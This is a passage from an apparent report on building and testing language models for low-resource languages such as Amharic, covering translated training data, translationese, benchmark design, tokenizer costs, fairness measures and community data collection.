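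| Rewriting | Global MMLU | INCLUDE | Maths | Preferred, general requests | Preferred, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 47.0% | 56.2% | – | – |
| More natural | 53.1% | 46.9% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 63.8% |
| Adapted to the culture | 57.9% | 50.8% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Harder | 54.5% | 51.2% | 65.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| Half adapted, half harder | 57.2% | 51.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% | 66.9% |

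More natural wording barely changed the exam and maths scores, but it raised the judge's ratings of full answers, especially in creative writing. As in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a builder who used only multiple-choice tests would have missed the improvement.

Cultural adaptation helped more widely. It added 7 points on the Global MMLU questions that depend on cultural or regional knowledge and 2 on the rest. It also added almost 10 points in maths, which cultural knowledge cannot explain, so the rewriting must have improved the requests in some other way too. The harder requests drew answers more than twice as long, which gave the model more text to learn from. The answers to the culturally adapted requests were slightly shorter than the baseline's, so length does not explain the benefit of adaptation.

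Rewritten requests did better than plain translations, but Mora and colleagues did not compare them with requests written by native speakers. Both tests with full answers used translated requests in every language except English. People confirmed the judge's preference for the mixed version, but only in two high-resource languages. The results were weaker in languages that Gemma handles less well. In Basque and Welsh, making the requests more natural lowered the maths score. The method also needs a model that already writes the language reasonably well, which rules out most of the world's languages.

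### Idioms after instruction tuning

Translated instructions can also damage what a model has already learned. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, measured this in Swedish with pairs of sentences. For example, Swedish speakers compare "apples and pears" where English speakers compare "apples and oranges", so one sentence has pears and the other has oranges. The model passes if it assigns lower perplexity to the sentence with the Swedish idiom, and guessing would score 50%.

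The test has 479 idioms, some of which have no equivalent in English or German. Another set, taken from a book about translated Swedish, contrasts translationese with natural phrasing. For "I enjoy drawing", the literal version uses *njuter av*, while a Swede would more naturally write *tycker om*. Kunz tested three models before and after tuning on machine-translated instructions:

| Test | Small model, Swedish only | Small model, English then Swedish | 8-billion-parameter model |
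|---|---|---|---|
| All idioms | 63% → 49% | 82% → 68% | 94% → 89% |
| Idioms without an English or German equivalent | 62% → 40% | 77% → 59% | 92% → 84% |
| Natural phrasing or translationese | 58% → 50% | 69% → 50% | 82% → 60% |
| Grammar, spelling and punctuation | 89% → 87% | 93% → 92% | 95% → 94% |

The models' grammar barely changed, but on natural phrasing the large model lost more than two-thirds of its above-chance accuracy, and the small ones lost all of it. Most of the damage happened early in tuning, so using fewer translated examples may not prevent it. A quick look at the data would not have revealed the problem either. For the small models, Kunz had told the translator to write idiomatic Swedish, and an inspection of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese.

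No model in the experiment learned from native Swedish instructions, so translation may not be the only cause. Instruction data is also formal and technical, which Kunz suspects makes idioms less likely too. In a later test by Kunz and colleagues, the effect of tuning varied. The test compared natural Swedish with OPUS-MT translations, using their 600 subtitle sentences. The large Swedish model chose the natural version 57% of the time before tuning and 53% after, while a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 55% to 58%. But on the pairs from the book, the same Gemma model fell from 71% to 60%.

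The subtitle test also showed that English in the prompt can easily influence the result. When the prompt asked for a translation and included the English sentence, the tuned Gemma model chose the natural Swedish version only 49% of the time. A test of how a model writes Swedish should therefore leave out the English sentence.

### Translationese in text that models write

Sentence pairs test which of two given versions a model chooses. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, instead looked for translationese in text that models write directly in a language. They trained a classifier for each of five languages on original texts and human translations. The texts were European Parliament speeches for German, Spanish, Greek and English, and Wikipedia articles for Pashto.

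The classifier ignores the subject of a text and measures features such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, sequences of word types and the frequency of small words. It labels a text as translated if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b > 0

where each x is a feature's value, each w is the weight the classifier learned for it, and b is a constant. In German, *auch* ("also") has a weight of −0.327, because it is more common in original German, and *äußerst* ("extremely") has a weight of +0.200. On new texts by people, the classifiers were right more than 99% of the time, except in Pashto, where they were right 87.5% of the time.

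The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B the opening sentence of a speech and asked them to continue it in the same language. For Pashto, they asked for the beginning of an encyclopedia article.

| Language | Gemini texts labelled as translated | Llama texts labelled as translated |
|---|---|---|
| German | 60.2% | 37.6% |
| Spanish | 56.6% | 34.7% |

The classifier also labelled some of the models' English as translated, although English was the main language of their training. Part of what it detects may be the general style of AI-written text. This effect in English almost disappeared when the researchers used a cleaner set of speeches, all by confirmed native speakers. The classifier still labelled German texts as translated 18 to 26 percentage points more often than English ones, and this gap is the better estimate of the effect of language.

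Greek and Pashto had less translationese than German and Spanish. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on fewer translations in Greek and Pashto. That is hard to reconcile with evidence from Thompson and colleagues that machine translation makes up more of the web in low-resource languages. A simpler explanation for Pashto is that some of the "original" Wikipedia articles were translations, so the classifier would have learned the wrong distinction.

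The researchers cannot say whether the models imitate translated training data or work partly in English internally. The traces are also hard for people to notice. The models avoided conspicuous words such as *äußerst*, but used *auch* about as rarely as translators do. A German annotator who read single sentences marked none of Gemini's as translated, though the percentages suggest that the annotator saw only about eight of them. Nobody can judge from one sentence whether a writer uses *auch* too rarely, so speakers should read whole texts when they judge a model's writing.

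### How translated tests mislead

Translation can change the difficulty of a question. Suppose a test asks whether "a woman is pouring coffee" follows from "a woman is pouring coffee for her guests". If the translator uses two different verbs for "pouring", the sentences share fewer words than in English, and a model that relies on shared words is more likely to get the answer wrong. A model trained on translations has had practice with such mismatches. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed that even small traces of translation can change test results considerably. According to Chen and colleagues, that paper also supports the view that training on translated data raises scores on translated tests. If so, a builder who uses a translated test to judge translated training data is likely to overrate it.

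Translating a question also leaves its topic unchanged. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), 200 people reviewed 2,850 questions from MMLU, 50 from each of its 57 subjects. At least three people judged whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. By majority vote, 28% of the questions did.

Most of that knowledge was Western. Among the questions tied to one culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, 4% South Asian and 1.1% African. Among those tied to one region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. The share of questions that required cultural or regional knowledge was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. A model can therefore score well on the Amharic version by correctly answering questions about American law and history, even if it can't answer any about Ethiopia.

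Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. Compared with the ranking on all 2,850 questions, an average of 5.7 models changed places on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others. This difference probably overstates the effect of culture. The other questions make up 72% of the total, so the ranking on them is bound to resemble the overall one. More than half of the sensitive questions also come from the humanities, and some models may simply be better at those subjects.

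Their remedy is to report the two groups separately. *MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, goes further and leaves out culturally sensitive questions. GPT-4o selected them and flagged many more than human experts did. Removing them makes comparisons fairer, but the test then cannot show whether a model knows the speakers' own culture.

Multiple-choice tests, translated or not, also reveal little about a model's writing, as the MultiSynt/MT experiments in Swedish showed.

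### Tests that start from the language

INCLUDE, a test in 44 languages, avoids translation by using questions from local academic and professional exams. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) notes that such exams cover local history, politics, culture and geography. Because the questions are multiple-choice, INCLUDE measures how accurately a model answers questions about a place but not how well it writes. Exams exist mainly in languages that schools and professional bodies use, which excludes many low-resource languages.

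Tests with images often rely on translation too, including two-thirds of the 23 that Manea and Libovický reviewed. One example is XVNLI, where the model sees a photograph and decides whether a second statement agrees with the first. In an Arabic item, a child plays with her father's boots in one sentence and her mother's shoe in the other. Speakers of any language can answer this, so it is useful for comparing languages, but it doesn't test whether the model recognises things specific to the Arab world.

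MaRVL is a true-or-false test that uses local pictures and statements. A similar item in Amharic could show one woman pouring coffee from a jebena and another using a metal kettle, with the statement "Both women are pouring from a jebena." To answer correctly, a model has to match the word "jebena" to the right pot. A test translated from English would be unlikely to include the word or the pot.

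### The case for translated tests

Translated tests are still the simplest way to compare how well a model works in different languages, since every language gets the same questions. As Manea and Libovický point out, some answers should also be the same everywhere. For example, the Pythagorean theorem and the correct dose of a medicine do not depend on the language.

Translation errors in a test can distort the comparison, because a low score could reflect those errors as well as the model's own mistakes. For Global MMLU, Singh and colleagues had people review a sample of the Google Translate translations, and the reviewers edited 36.9% of those they checked. A language counted as checked by its community if people had edited or translated at least 50 of its roughly 14,000 questions. Amharic is one of these languages, so most of its questions are still machine translations.

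Test builders can also translate questions from the local language into English. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) provides its questions about Sweden in both Swedish and English, so the scores in the two languages are comparable even though the subject is local. The paper found that further pretraining on Swedish taught a model many new facts about Sweden but also made it forget some it had known.

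### A minimum set of tests for a new language

A builder working on Amharic could use the following set of tests to cover writing, local knowledge and general ability, since no single test measures all three. The suggested sizes are based on what a small team can manage.

| Test | How to make it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sentence pairs | Speakers write natural sentences and change one thing in each, using a grammatical mistake in half and literal English phrasing in the other half | Whether the model has learned grammar and idiom, and whether instruction tuning damaged them |
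| 500 local questions | Speakers write them or take them from exams, and translate them into English | What the model knows about Ethiopia, and in which language |
| 200 open requests | Speakers write requests they would really make, then compare two models' answers without knowing which is which | Whether the answers are useful and sound natural |
| 400 translated questions | The builder takes an existing test, such as the smaller edition of Global MMLU, and speakers correct every item | How the model's general ability compares with its ability in other languages |
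| 300 local pictures, for models that use images | Speakers take photographs and write true and false statements about them | Whether the model recognises local things and knows their names |

Both versions in each sentence pair should have about the same number of tokens, because differences in length can distort the comparison. Half of the translated questions should be culturally sensitive and half culturally neutral, with each half scored separately. The smaller edition of Global MMLU has 200 questions of each kind per language, but its 15 languages besides English do not include Amharic, so the builder would have to translate the questions into Amharic.

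These tests can detect large differences but not small ones. For a test with n questions and a share p of correct answers, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% on a 500-question test has a 95% margin of error of 4.4 percentage points either way. A test of that size would clearly show the drop from 82% to 60% in Kunz's experiment, but it could easily miss the average gap of 2.5 points on CMMLU. Measuring a score to within 2.5 points takes about 1,500 questions. Comparing models on the same questions helps somewhat, because no model gets an easier set.

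The tests are most useful in combination. If the model answers a question about Ethiopia correctly in English but not in Amharic, it has learned the fact but needs more training in Amharic. If it fails in both, the builder needs to find or commission text about the subject. If the model handles idioms worse after instruction tuning but its grammar is unchanged, the builder should examine the instruction data first. The builder can then replace a few hundred translated examples with ones written by speakers, tune the model again and rerun the pairs. If the model does well on every multiple-choice test but speakers dislike its answers to their own requests, the builder should trust the speakers' judgment over the test scores.

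## Judging how well each language community is served

The tests that a builder uses for one language can also show which communities AI serves well. As of late 2026, the strongest models answer exam questions in Swahili and in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria, almost as well as in English. Smaller models still make many more mistakes in those languages, and most of the world's languages have no published scores.

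### Exam scores in late 2026

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives the Global MMLU scores of four of the company's models in 14 languages, as percentages of each model's English score. The best of the four, Claude Fable 5.2, reaches at least 99.2% in 13 of the languages and 98.5% in Yoruba. In October 2025, an earlier version listed five models with much larger gaps between English and the other languages.

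| Language | Weakest of five models, 2025 | Best of five models, 2025 | Claude Haiku 5.5, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.1% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 72.9% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

The 2025 test used different translations of the English questions, so the two years' results are only roughly comparable. But the change in translations alone is very unlikely to explain the rise from 78.9% to 98.5% in Yoruba. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, now does better in Yoruba than the best of the five models did in 2025.

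Reporting a score as a percentage of the English score can make a gap look smaller than it is to a user. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly in English, a Yoruba score of 98.5% of that means it answers 93.6% correctly in Yoruba, so its mistakes rise from 5.0% of questions to 6.4%. If a smaller model answers 90% correctly in English, a Yoruba score of 87.0% of that means it answers 78.3% correctly, so its mistakes more than double, from 10% to 21.7%. The published scores also come from the setting at which the models reason longest before answering, so people who use a cheaper setting with less reasoning may see larger gaps.

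Global MMLU covers 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa, but the company's table covers only 15. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1 gives an average of 94.0% across all 42. Such an average can hide a poorly served language, because one language scoring 20 points below the rest would lower it by less than half a point.

Fable 5.1 also averaged 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, including Odia and Punjabi. The best models' progress therefore extends beyond translated questions about the West, at least for India. There is no comparable figure for Chichewa. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they are weak evidence of how well the models write.

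### The World Bank's analysis

The World Bank's figures from August 2026 look much worse. Its *World Development Report 2026* gives an average gap of about 45 percentage points between English and French on one side and 16 low-resource African languages on the other, in tests of language understanding, mathematics and general knowledge. The report also states that ChatGPT recognises only 10% to 20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak.

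Both figures come from earlier research, and the first is an average over all the models studied, so they describe typical older models rather than today's best. Fable 5.2 scores so well in Yoruba, another Nigerian language, that it is hard to believe a leading model of late 2026 would fail to recognise most Hausa sentences.

The World Bank's own analysis in *How well does AI speak your language?*, published on 21 August, measures the web rather than the models. The economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler plotted the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses with pages in it. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses.

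According to the World Bank, 19% of the world's people speak English, and 45% of web addresses are in English, about 2.4 times its proportional share. Languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries, including some with hundreds of millions of speakers, have much less than their proportional share.

Mahler concludes that AI models often lack the accuracy and nuance to be useful in these languages. His chart supports this only indirectly, because he did not test any models. Counts of web addresses also include machine-translated and mislabelled pages. A language's share of the web does not by itself determine how well a model handles it, since one model has scored 99.2% of its English result in Swahili. The chart is more useful as a measure of how much text other developers can easily collect.

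Models can serve some speakers of a language worse than others. More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but what they speak at home differs a great deal from the formal written language. The World Bank cites an experiment in which researchers replaced one key term in a formal Arabic sentence with its Egyptian equivalent. One leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%, and another's from 90% to about 55%. A good score for "Arabic" may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will understand an Egyptian user. Researchers have also found that models' safeguards against harmful requests tend to be weaker in low-resource languages.

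### How much of the gap comes from training data

Models that process images have larger gaps, and outside researchers have studied them in more detail. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) tests 12 openly available models in 14 languages, using pairs of pictures that differ in one detail. In one pair, a man feeds an elephant over a fence in the original photograph and a giraffe in the edited copy. Each picture has a caption that fits only that picture.

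For each of 953 such pairs, the model has to choose the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. It passes only if all four choices are correct. The seven CLIP-type models would pass about one pair in six by chance. The other five models, which are chatbots that accept images, answer each question twice, with the options in both orders, so they would almost never pass by guessing.

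The table shows four of the models. FineWeb2 leaves out English, so the first row has no corpus size.

| Language | Web text in FineWeb2 | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3 VL | SigLIP 2 (SO400M) | MEXMA-SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 56.9% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 67.8% |
| Russian | 6,400 GB | 61.0% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| Japanese | about 1,650 GB | 51.0% | 68.6% | 51.1% | 64.2% |
| Hindi | 130 GB | 52.3% | 69.5% | 61.1% | 68.4% |
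| Slovak | 92 GB | 47.2% | 62.3% | 65.9% | 67.1% |
| Azerbaijani | 29 GB | 42.5% | 50.4% | 42.7% | 65.7% |

The 12 models averaged 61.7% accuracy in English and 36.4% in Azerbaijani. To find out why, the researchers compared the languages' ranking by accuracy with their rankings on other measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The amount of text in FineWeb2 was the best predictor, with an average correlation of 0.56, followed by the number of Wikipedia articles (0.53) and grammatical and other structural similarity to English (0.46). The correlation for Joshi and colleagues' resource classes was only 0.34.

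Manea and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data matters more than cross-lingual transfer from English. That is plausible, but with only 14 languages, the difference between correlations of 0.56 and 0.46 could easily be due to chance. The models' developers also don't disclose their training data in detail, so FineWeb2 is only a stand-in for it. Squaring the correlation gives a rough estimate that corpus size accounts for about a third of the variation in the languages' ranking, averaged over the 12 models.

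The model's design probably explains much of the rest. Japanese has over 50 times as much web text as Azerbaijani, but SigLIP 2 does almost 20 points worse in Japanese than in English. MEXMA-SigLIP 2 combines an image part from the SigLIP family with a different text part, built to give sentences with the same meaning similar representations in many languages. It scores 65.7% in Azerbaijani, only 2.1 points below its English score. The pictures are the same for every model, so SigLIP 2's poor result in Azerbaijani comes largely from how it processes text.

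Anthropic's results support the same conclusion. People cannot have written enough new Yoruba text in a year to explain the rise in Yoruba scores. Better use of the same text, more transfer from other languages, machine-generated training data and longer reasoning could all have contributed. Anthropic does not publish how much text it uses in each language, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one contributed.

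The MultiInpaintCOCO results cover chatbots with 2 to 12 billion parameters, so they do not apply to the largest models of late 2026. The pictures come from COCO and mostly show North American scenes. Native speakers corrected machine translations of COCO's English captions, so a passing score in Azerbaijani shows only that a model can read Azerbaijani captions of those scenes.

### A preference for English captions

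Manea and colleagues also gave the models one picture with two captions in different languages, only one of them correct. Most models chose a wrong English caption over a right one in another language more often than the reverse. Random mistakes would have favoured each language about equally. Per 100 picture pairs, there were 24 more mistakes in favour of English than in favour of Azerbaijani. The difference was 15 for Slovak, 9 for German and 5 for Hindi.

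Poor knowledge of the other language does not fully explain the preference for English. Gemma 3 did at least as well in Ukrainian, Greek and Arabic as in English when all the captions were in one language, but it still favoured English over all three when it had to choose between languages. Qwen 3 VL showed almost no preference, so developers can avoid the problem. The English instructions given to the chatbots might have tilted the results, but French instructions produced much the same pattern.

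The preference appears mainly when the captions differ in a small detail. One of the strongest cases involved the difference between "small" and "tiny", which is less clear in the other languages than in English. When the wrong caption described an unrelated picture, the models rarely chose it.

Suppose a museum in Addis Ababa has photographs with captions in Amharic and English, and a visitor searches with a picture of a jebena, a coffee pot. A system with this preference could rank the English caption "A black jug on a tray" above the correct Amharic one. The test did not include Amharic, but Azerbaijani, which had the least web text of the languages tested, had the largest disadvantage. A builder can check for the problem by mixing languages in a test, since separate scores for each language will not reveal it.

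### Why the same sentence can cost more

Even when a model answers equally well in two languages, it may need many more tokens in one of them. The difference comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build it before they train the model, usually by the following method:

1. The vocabulary starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text.
2. A program finds the pair of neighbouring entries that occurs most often in a large sample of text and adds the combination to the vocabulary as a new entry.
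3. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size, such as 100,000 entries.

Languages with a lot of text in the sample get most of the vocabulary entries. If the sample has 1,000 times as much English as Amharic, a sequence that occurs once in a million English words appears in the sample as often as one that occurs once in a thousand Amharic words. So rare English words can get their own entries before common Amharic words do.

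The script adds to the difference. Computers usually store a plain Latin letter as one byte, a Greek letter as two and an Amharic character as three. The word *jebena* has three characters in Amharic script, so it takes up nine bytes. A tokenizer with no entries for Amharic would split it into nine tokens, while the English "coffee pot" might need two.

The ratio of tokens in a language to tokens in English, for the same content, measures how much a tokenizer disadvantages that language. Manea and colleagues found a ratio of 2.8 for Greek and Hindi with the Qwen models' tokenizers. The MultiSynt/MT corpus contains translations of the same 100 billion English tokens, so it allows a similar calculation with another tokenizer. Its ratios are about 1.0 for Spanish, 1.5 for Icelandic and 1.8 for Maltese.

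Suppose a clinic's chatbot reads an 8,000-token medical guideline and a 200-token question, then writes a 400-token answer. These are the English lengths. The provider charges $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, and the model can handle 128,000 tokens at once. The prices and lengths are invented, but the Hindi column uses the measured ratio of 2.8.

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
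| Tokens read | 8,200 | 22,960 |
| Tokens written | 400 | 1,120 |
| Cost of one answer | 1.02 cents | 2.86 cents |
| Answers for $100 | about 9,800 | about 3,500 |
| Guidelines that fit, with room for the question and answer | 15 | 5 |

The Hindi answer also takes longer, because the model writes one token at a time. Some of the computing grows faster than the cost in the table, because many models compare each token with all those before it. The number of comparisons rises with the square of the length, here by a factor of almost 8.

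More tokens do not necessarily mean worse answers. Greek and Hindi need more tokens than English, but Qwen 3 VL scored 70.5% in Greek and 69.5% in Hindi on MultiInpaintCOCO, close to its 72.3% in English. It scored only 50.4% in Azerbaijani, even though Azerbaijani text splits into fewer, fairly long tokens. Languages with similar accuracy can therefore need very different numbers of tokens, and fixing the tokenizer may do little for accuracy.

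Higher costs fall on people who are already less able to pay. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries in May 2025. Language is only one reason for this gap. In low-income countries, a mobile package with 5 gigabytes of data costs more than 15% of an average person's total budget, so many people could not afford to use a chatbot even if it worked perfectly in their language.

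### Three standards of fairness

These results suggest three standards for judging whether a model serves language communities fairly.

| Standard | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | The same question gets an equally good answer in every language | The same questions in every language |
| Equal cost | The same task takes about as much money, time and working space | Tokens and prices for the same texts |
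| Equal standing for local knowledge | The model handles what each community asks about as well as it handles what English speakers ask about | Native-authored tests, with speakers as judges |

A model can meet one standard and fail another. Qwen 3 VL comes close to equal accuracy in Hindi but not to equal cost. A model could also answer every MMLU question correctly in Amharic, at the same price as in English, yet fail to identify abol as the first round of coffee in an Ethiopian coffee ceremony.

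The third standard is the hardest to measure, because scores on tests originally written in each language are not directly comparable. Developers can still compare the share of answers that speakers in each community find useful, although some communities may judge more strictly than others.

Translated data can help most with equal accuracy, since it mainly improves general knowledge. It can also help with equal cost if developers add it to the tokenizer's training sample. They may not need it for that, because a tokenizer can learn common words from far less text than a model needs. Even a small native corpus would help if developers gave it enough weight in the sample. A provider could also make prices equal by charging for content rather than tokens, although the Hindi guideline would still take up more of the model's context window.

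Data translated from English largely cannot meet the third standard, because it covers only what someone has written in English. A developer who uses both translated training data and translated tests can report equal accuracy without noticing that the model lacks local knowledge.

### Averaging over languages or over speakers

Developers who serve many languages usually want a single score, and the way they calculate it can decide which model looks fairer. The following scores are invented:

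| Language | Speakers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 million | 92% | 86% |
| Second | 60 million | 88% | 84% |
| Third | 3 million | 60% | 80% |
| Fourth | 1 million | 52% | 78% |
| Average over languages | | 73.0% | 82.0% |
| Average over speakers | | 91.0% | 85.6% |

Model B wins by 9 points if every language counts equally, and Model A wins by more than 5 if every speaker does. Both averages are special cases of one formula, which weights languages in the same way as the formula for rebalancing training data:

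score = Σ s_i^α · a_i / Σ s_i^α

where s_i is the number of speakers of language i and a_i is the model's accuracy in it. With α = 0, the formula gives the average over languages, and with α = 1, the average over speakers. In this example, the two models tie at α ≈ 0.33.

Either average can be justified. A health ministry that wants to help as many people as possible has good reason to average over speakers. But that average gives the fourth language a weight of less than 0.3%, so a developer could drop the language with almost no effect on the score. An average over languages protects small communities from this, but it counts a gain for 1 million people as equal to the same gain for 300 million.

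Speaker counts can also include the same person in two rows, because many people speak a small language at home and a larger one at work. Model A's 52% on the fourth language harms its speakers less than it seems to if they all speak the first language fluently, but more than the average suggests if elders and young children speak only the fourth. The clearest solution is to publish the score for every language, along with the lowest one, which is 52% for Model A and 78% for Model B.

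### Serving people through English

A strong model may serve many needs in a low-resource language without having learned much of the language. One system translates the question into English, the model answers it in English, and another translates the answer back. If a translation preserves everything that matters with probability t, and the model answers correctly in English with probability a, the user gets a correct answer with a probability of roughly

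t · a · t = t²a

With t = 0.97 and a = 0.94, the result is 88%. If the model answers fewer than 88% of questions correctly when asked directly in the language, translation is the better choice. The formula assumes that every translation error ruins the answer and that the errors are independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A builder can find out which route is more accurate by testing both on a few hundred questions.

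This route has several advantages for general knowledge. It works as soon as a good translation system exists, and every improvement in the English model immediately reaches the other language. The main model also reads and writes English, so the user avoids most of the extra tokens the other language would need.

Translation can lose local words such as "jebena", as it can in captions. It is least reliable in the languages where models do worst, and some languages have no translation system. As models score better without translation, there is less reason to use it for languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

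### Serving people through contact languages

The linguist Steven Bird questions whether every language needs this technology. In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), as van Miltenburg summarises it, he separates about 500 institutional languages, which are used in schools, offices and the media, from some 6,500 mainly oral languages. Speakers of the oral languages may have no use for a tool such as an image captioner. They generally deal with outsiders in a contact language, one that both sides speak. Bird argues that developers should concentrate on those contact languages, many of which are among the 500.

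In Ethiopia, for example, speakers of many smaller languages use Amharic with people from elsewhere. On Bird's view, one good Amharic system could help them more than dozens of poor systems in languages that people rarely write. This approach would also keep data in the smaller languages from outside companies, which matters to communities that do not want their stories and names in a training corpus.

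Even if Bird is right, developers still have a lot to do. FineWeb2 has at least 10,000 documents in only about 200 languages, so hundreds of institutional languages probably have very little text. Anthropic's public table covers 15 languages, or about 3% of the 500 institutional languages. People who speak a contact language as a second language may also speak it differently from those who write it. If one Egyptian word can lower a model's accuracy by 29 points, a model trained on formal Amharic may not understand second-language speakers well.

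Bird's critics reply that relying on contact languages leaves communities dependent. A grandmother who speaks only the local language needs a relative to put her question to the chatbot, and she may not want that relative to know about her illness. Young people have one more reason to use the larger language, and people outside the community decide which services exist. In the World Bank's analysis, Mahler likewise calls for investment in text for underrepresented languages and in local AI development.

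Several regions have begun to build their own models. According to the World Bank, developers in Southeast Asia released 35 language models for the region between 2020 and 2024. The Indian company Sarvam AI trained models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters entirely in India, using more than 4,000 advanced chips that a government programme provided for six months. Nearly 200 specialists from 15 countries worked on Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America.

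Local models only partly reduce dependence. Latam-GPT is built on Llama 3, a model by the American company Meta. Few language communities could also obtain 4,000 chips. These projects focus on languages with many speakers, such as Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese, so they do little for the 6,500 languages Bird has in mind.

The disagreement is partly about what people need, which may vary by use even within one community. Some people may be content to fill in a tax form in the contact language but want a health service that their grandparents can talk to. Others may want recordings of their elders that no company can use. Developers who ask about these needs before choosing a language can avoid building tools the community doesn't want, such as a captioning system.

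## Collecting new data with the speakers

Some of the data a model needs is not on the web, and only speakers can supply it. Before asking them, a builder has to decide what the data is for, which variety of the language to collect and who should contribute. Later, the builder has to decide how to check the contributions and who may use them.

### What the data is for

A photo search engine needs captions, a clinic's chatbot needs questions and answers, and a telephone service for people who don't read needs speech. Data for one use may not help with another. When Gao and colleagues trained a chatbot only on native Czech alt text, it learned more names but scored lower at describing pictures.

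A tool's purpose also determines whose words its builder needs to collect. A Gates Foundation report warned that a model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water has broken as "thrown away water", according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). News articles and scripture may never contain the phrase she used. Someone building a tool for maternity clinics would have to ask midwives and mothers how they talk about labour.

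In 2026 the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which campaigns for a more multilingual internet, published a framework to help communities decide what data to collect. The framework is about the Minimum Viable Dataset, which CODI's *Call for Working Group Volunteers* defines as a dataset that is culturally relevant, ethically sourced and owned by the community.

In its drafts, the working group assesses a language in three ways. The table follows an AI-generated summary that the group's coordinator, Vergnolle, shared with members in *Finalizing the MVD Framework* (2026). The Amharic findings are invented.

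| Part | What it assesses | Possible finding for Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness class | How ready the language is for AI now | Plenty of web text, few captioned pictures |
| Capability tier | What data a kind of AI tool requires | An image search needs local photographs with captions |
| Gap analysis | What is missing in culture and governance | Nobody has agreed who may license the photographs |

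The group had trouble fitting these parts together. In February it was still trying to align six levels of readiness with three technical tiers (Vergnolle, 2026, *CODI MVD WG Meeting#13 minutes*). In late May, Vergnolle asked members whether the tiers described a language's present state or set minimum amounts of data for particular tools (Vergnolle, 2026, *Please review MVD Final Report v4 by 03 June 2026*). A builder would need those minimums to know how much data to collect.

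CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* (2026) leaves the choice of goal to each community, such as making its language searchable online, creating translation tools or supporting advanced AI applications. Whatever the goal, CODI holds that a language needs technical readiness, cultural representation and community governance together.

CODI also states that "translation is not representation", because a model can translate a language without representing its speakers' culture and knowledge. The pretraining experiments support this for idioms and local knowledge, though translated text improved scores on general subjects.

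Existing projects give a rough idea of how much data different tools need. The smallest models in *Goldfish* (2024), a collection of single-language text models for 350 languages, were trained on 5 megabytes of text, equivalent to roughly 800,000 words of English.

| Tool | Data per language | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition and translation | 50 hours of speech and 6,000 translated sentence pairs | Togo's target for its national languages |
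| Small text model | 5 megabytes to 1 gigabyte of text | The *Goldfish* models |
| Instruction-tuned chatbot | About 240 to 3,900 requests and answers | Native examples in the Aya dataset |
| Photo search | About 10,000 captioned photographs | The German and Japanese caption experiments |

People have used or planned to use these amounts, but nobody has shown that they are minimums. The amounts in the last two rows are also for starting from an existing model with some ability in the language.

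### Dialect and script

Collecting only the standard language is risky, as the experiment with Egyptian Arabic shows, but builders with little money are tempted to do it because covering more dialects leaves fewer examples of each. Google is funding an expensive alternative, Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across India, or about 190 hours in each of its nearly 800 districts.

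A small Amharic project could recruit speakers from Gondar and Wollo as well as Addis Ababa, and store each contributor's region and age group with the data. Developers could then test a model on each dialect separately or collect more data for one later. Without those labels, they would have to guess the dialect from the text, which is hardest for short sentences.

A language's script can cause problems before collection begins. CODI's *Language Infrastructure Framework*, a separate document from the dataset report, puts the encoding and display of the script first, because a phone without the right characters will show broken text whatever else the builder does. Amharic script works on modern phones, but many people type informal messages in Latin letters. The builder can keep those messages as written and add a version in Amharic script. If the builder converted everything and discarded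 the originals, the model would not be trained on text as people type it. The Latin-script Serbian that a detector labelled as Bosnian shows why the builder should record the script as well as the language.

### Finding contributors

Togo opened its data collection to the public in October 2026. The pilot, Voix du Togo ("Voices of Togo"), covers Kabiyè, Ewe and Moba, with support from the United Nations Development Programme. According to Togonews' *Le pays apprend ses langues grâce à l'IA* (2026), people register with a phone number and state which languages they speak, read or write. They earn money by reading texts aloud, transcribing recordings, translating and checking other people's work. Field agents visit areas where phones and internet access are scarce.

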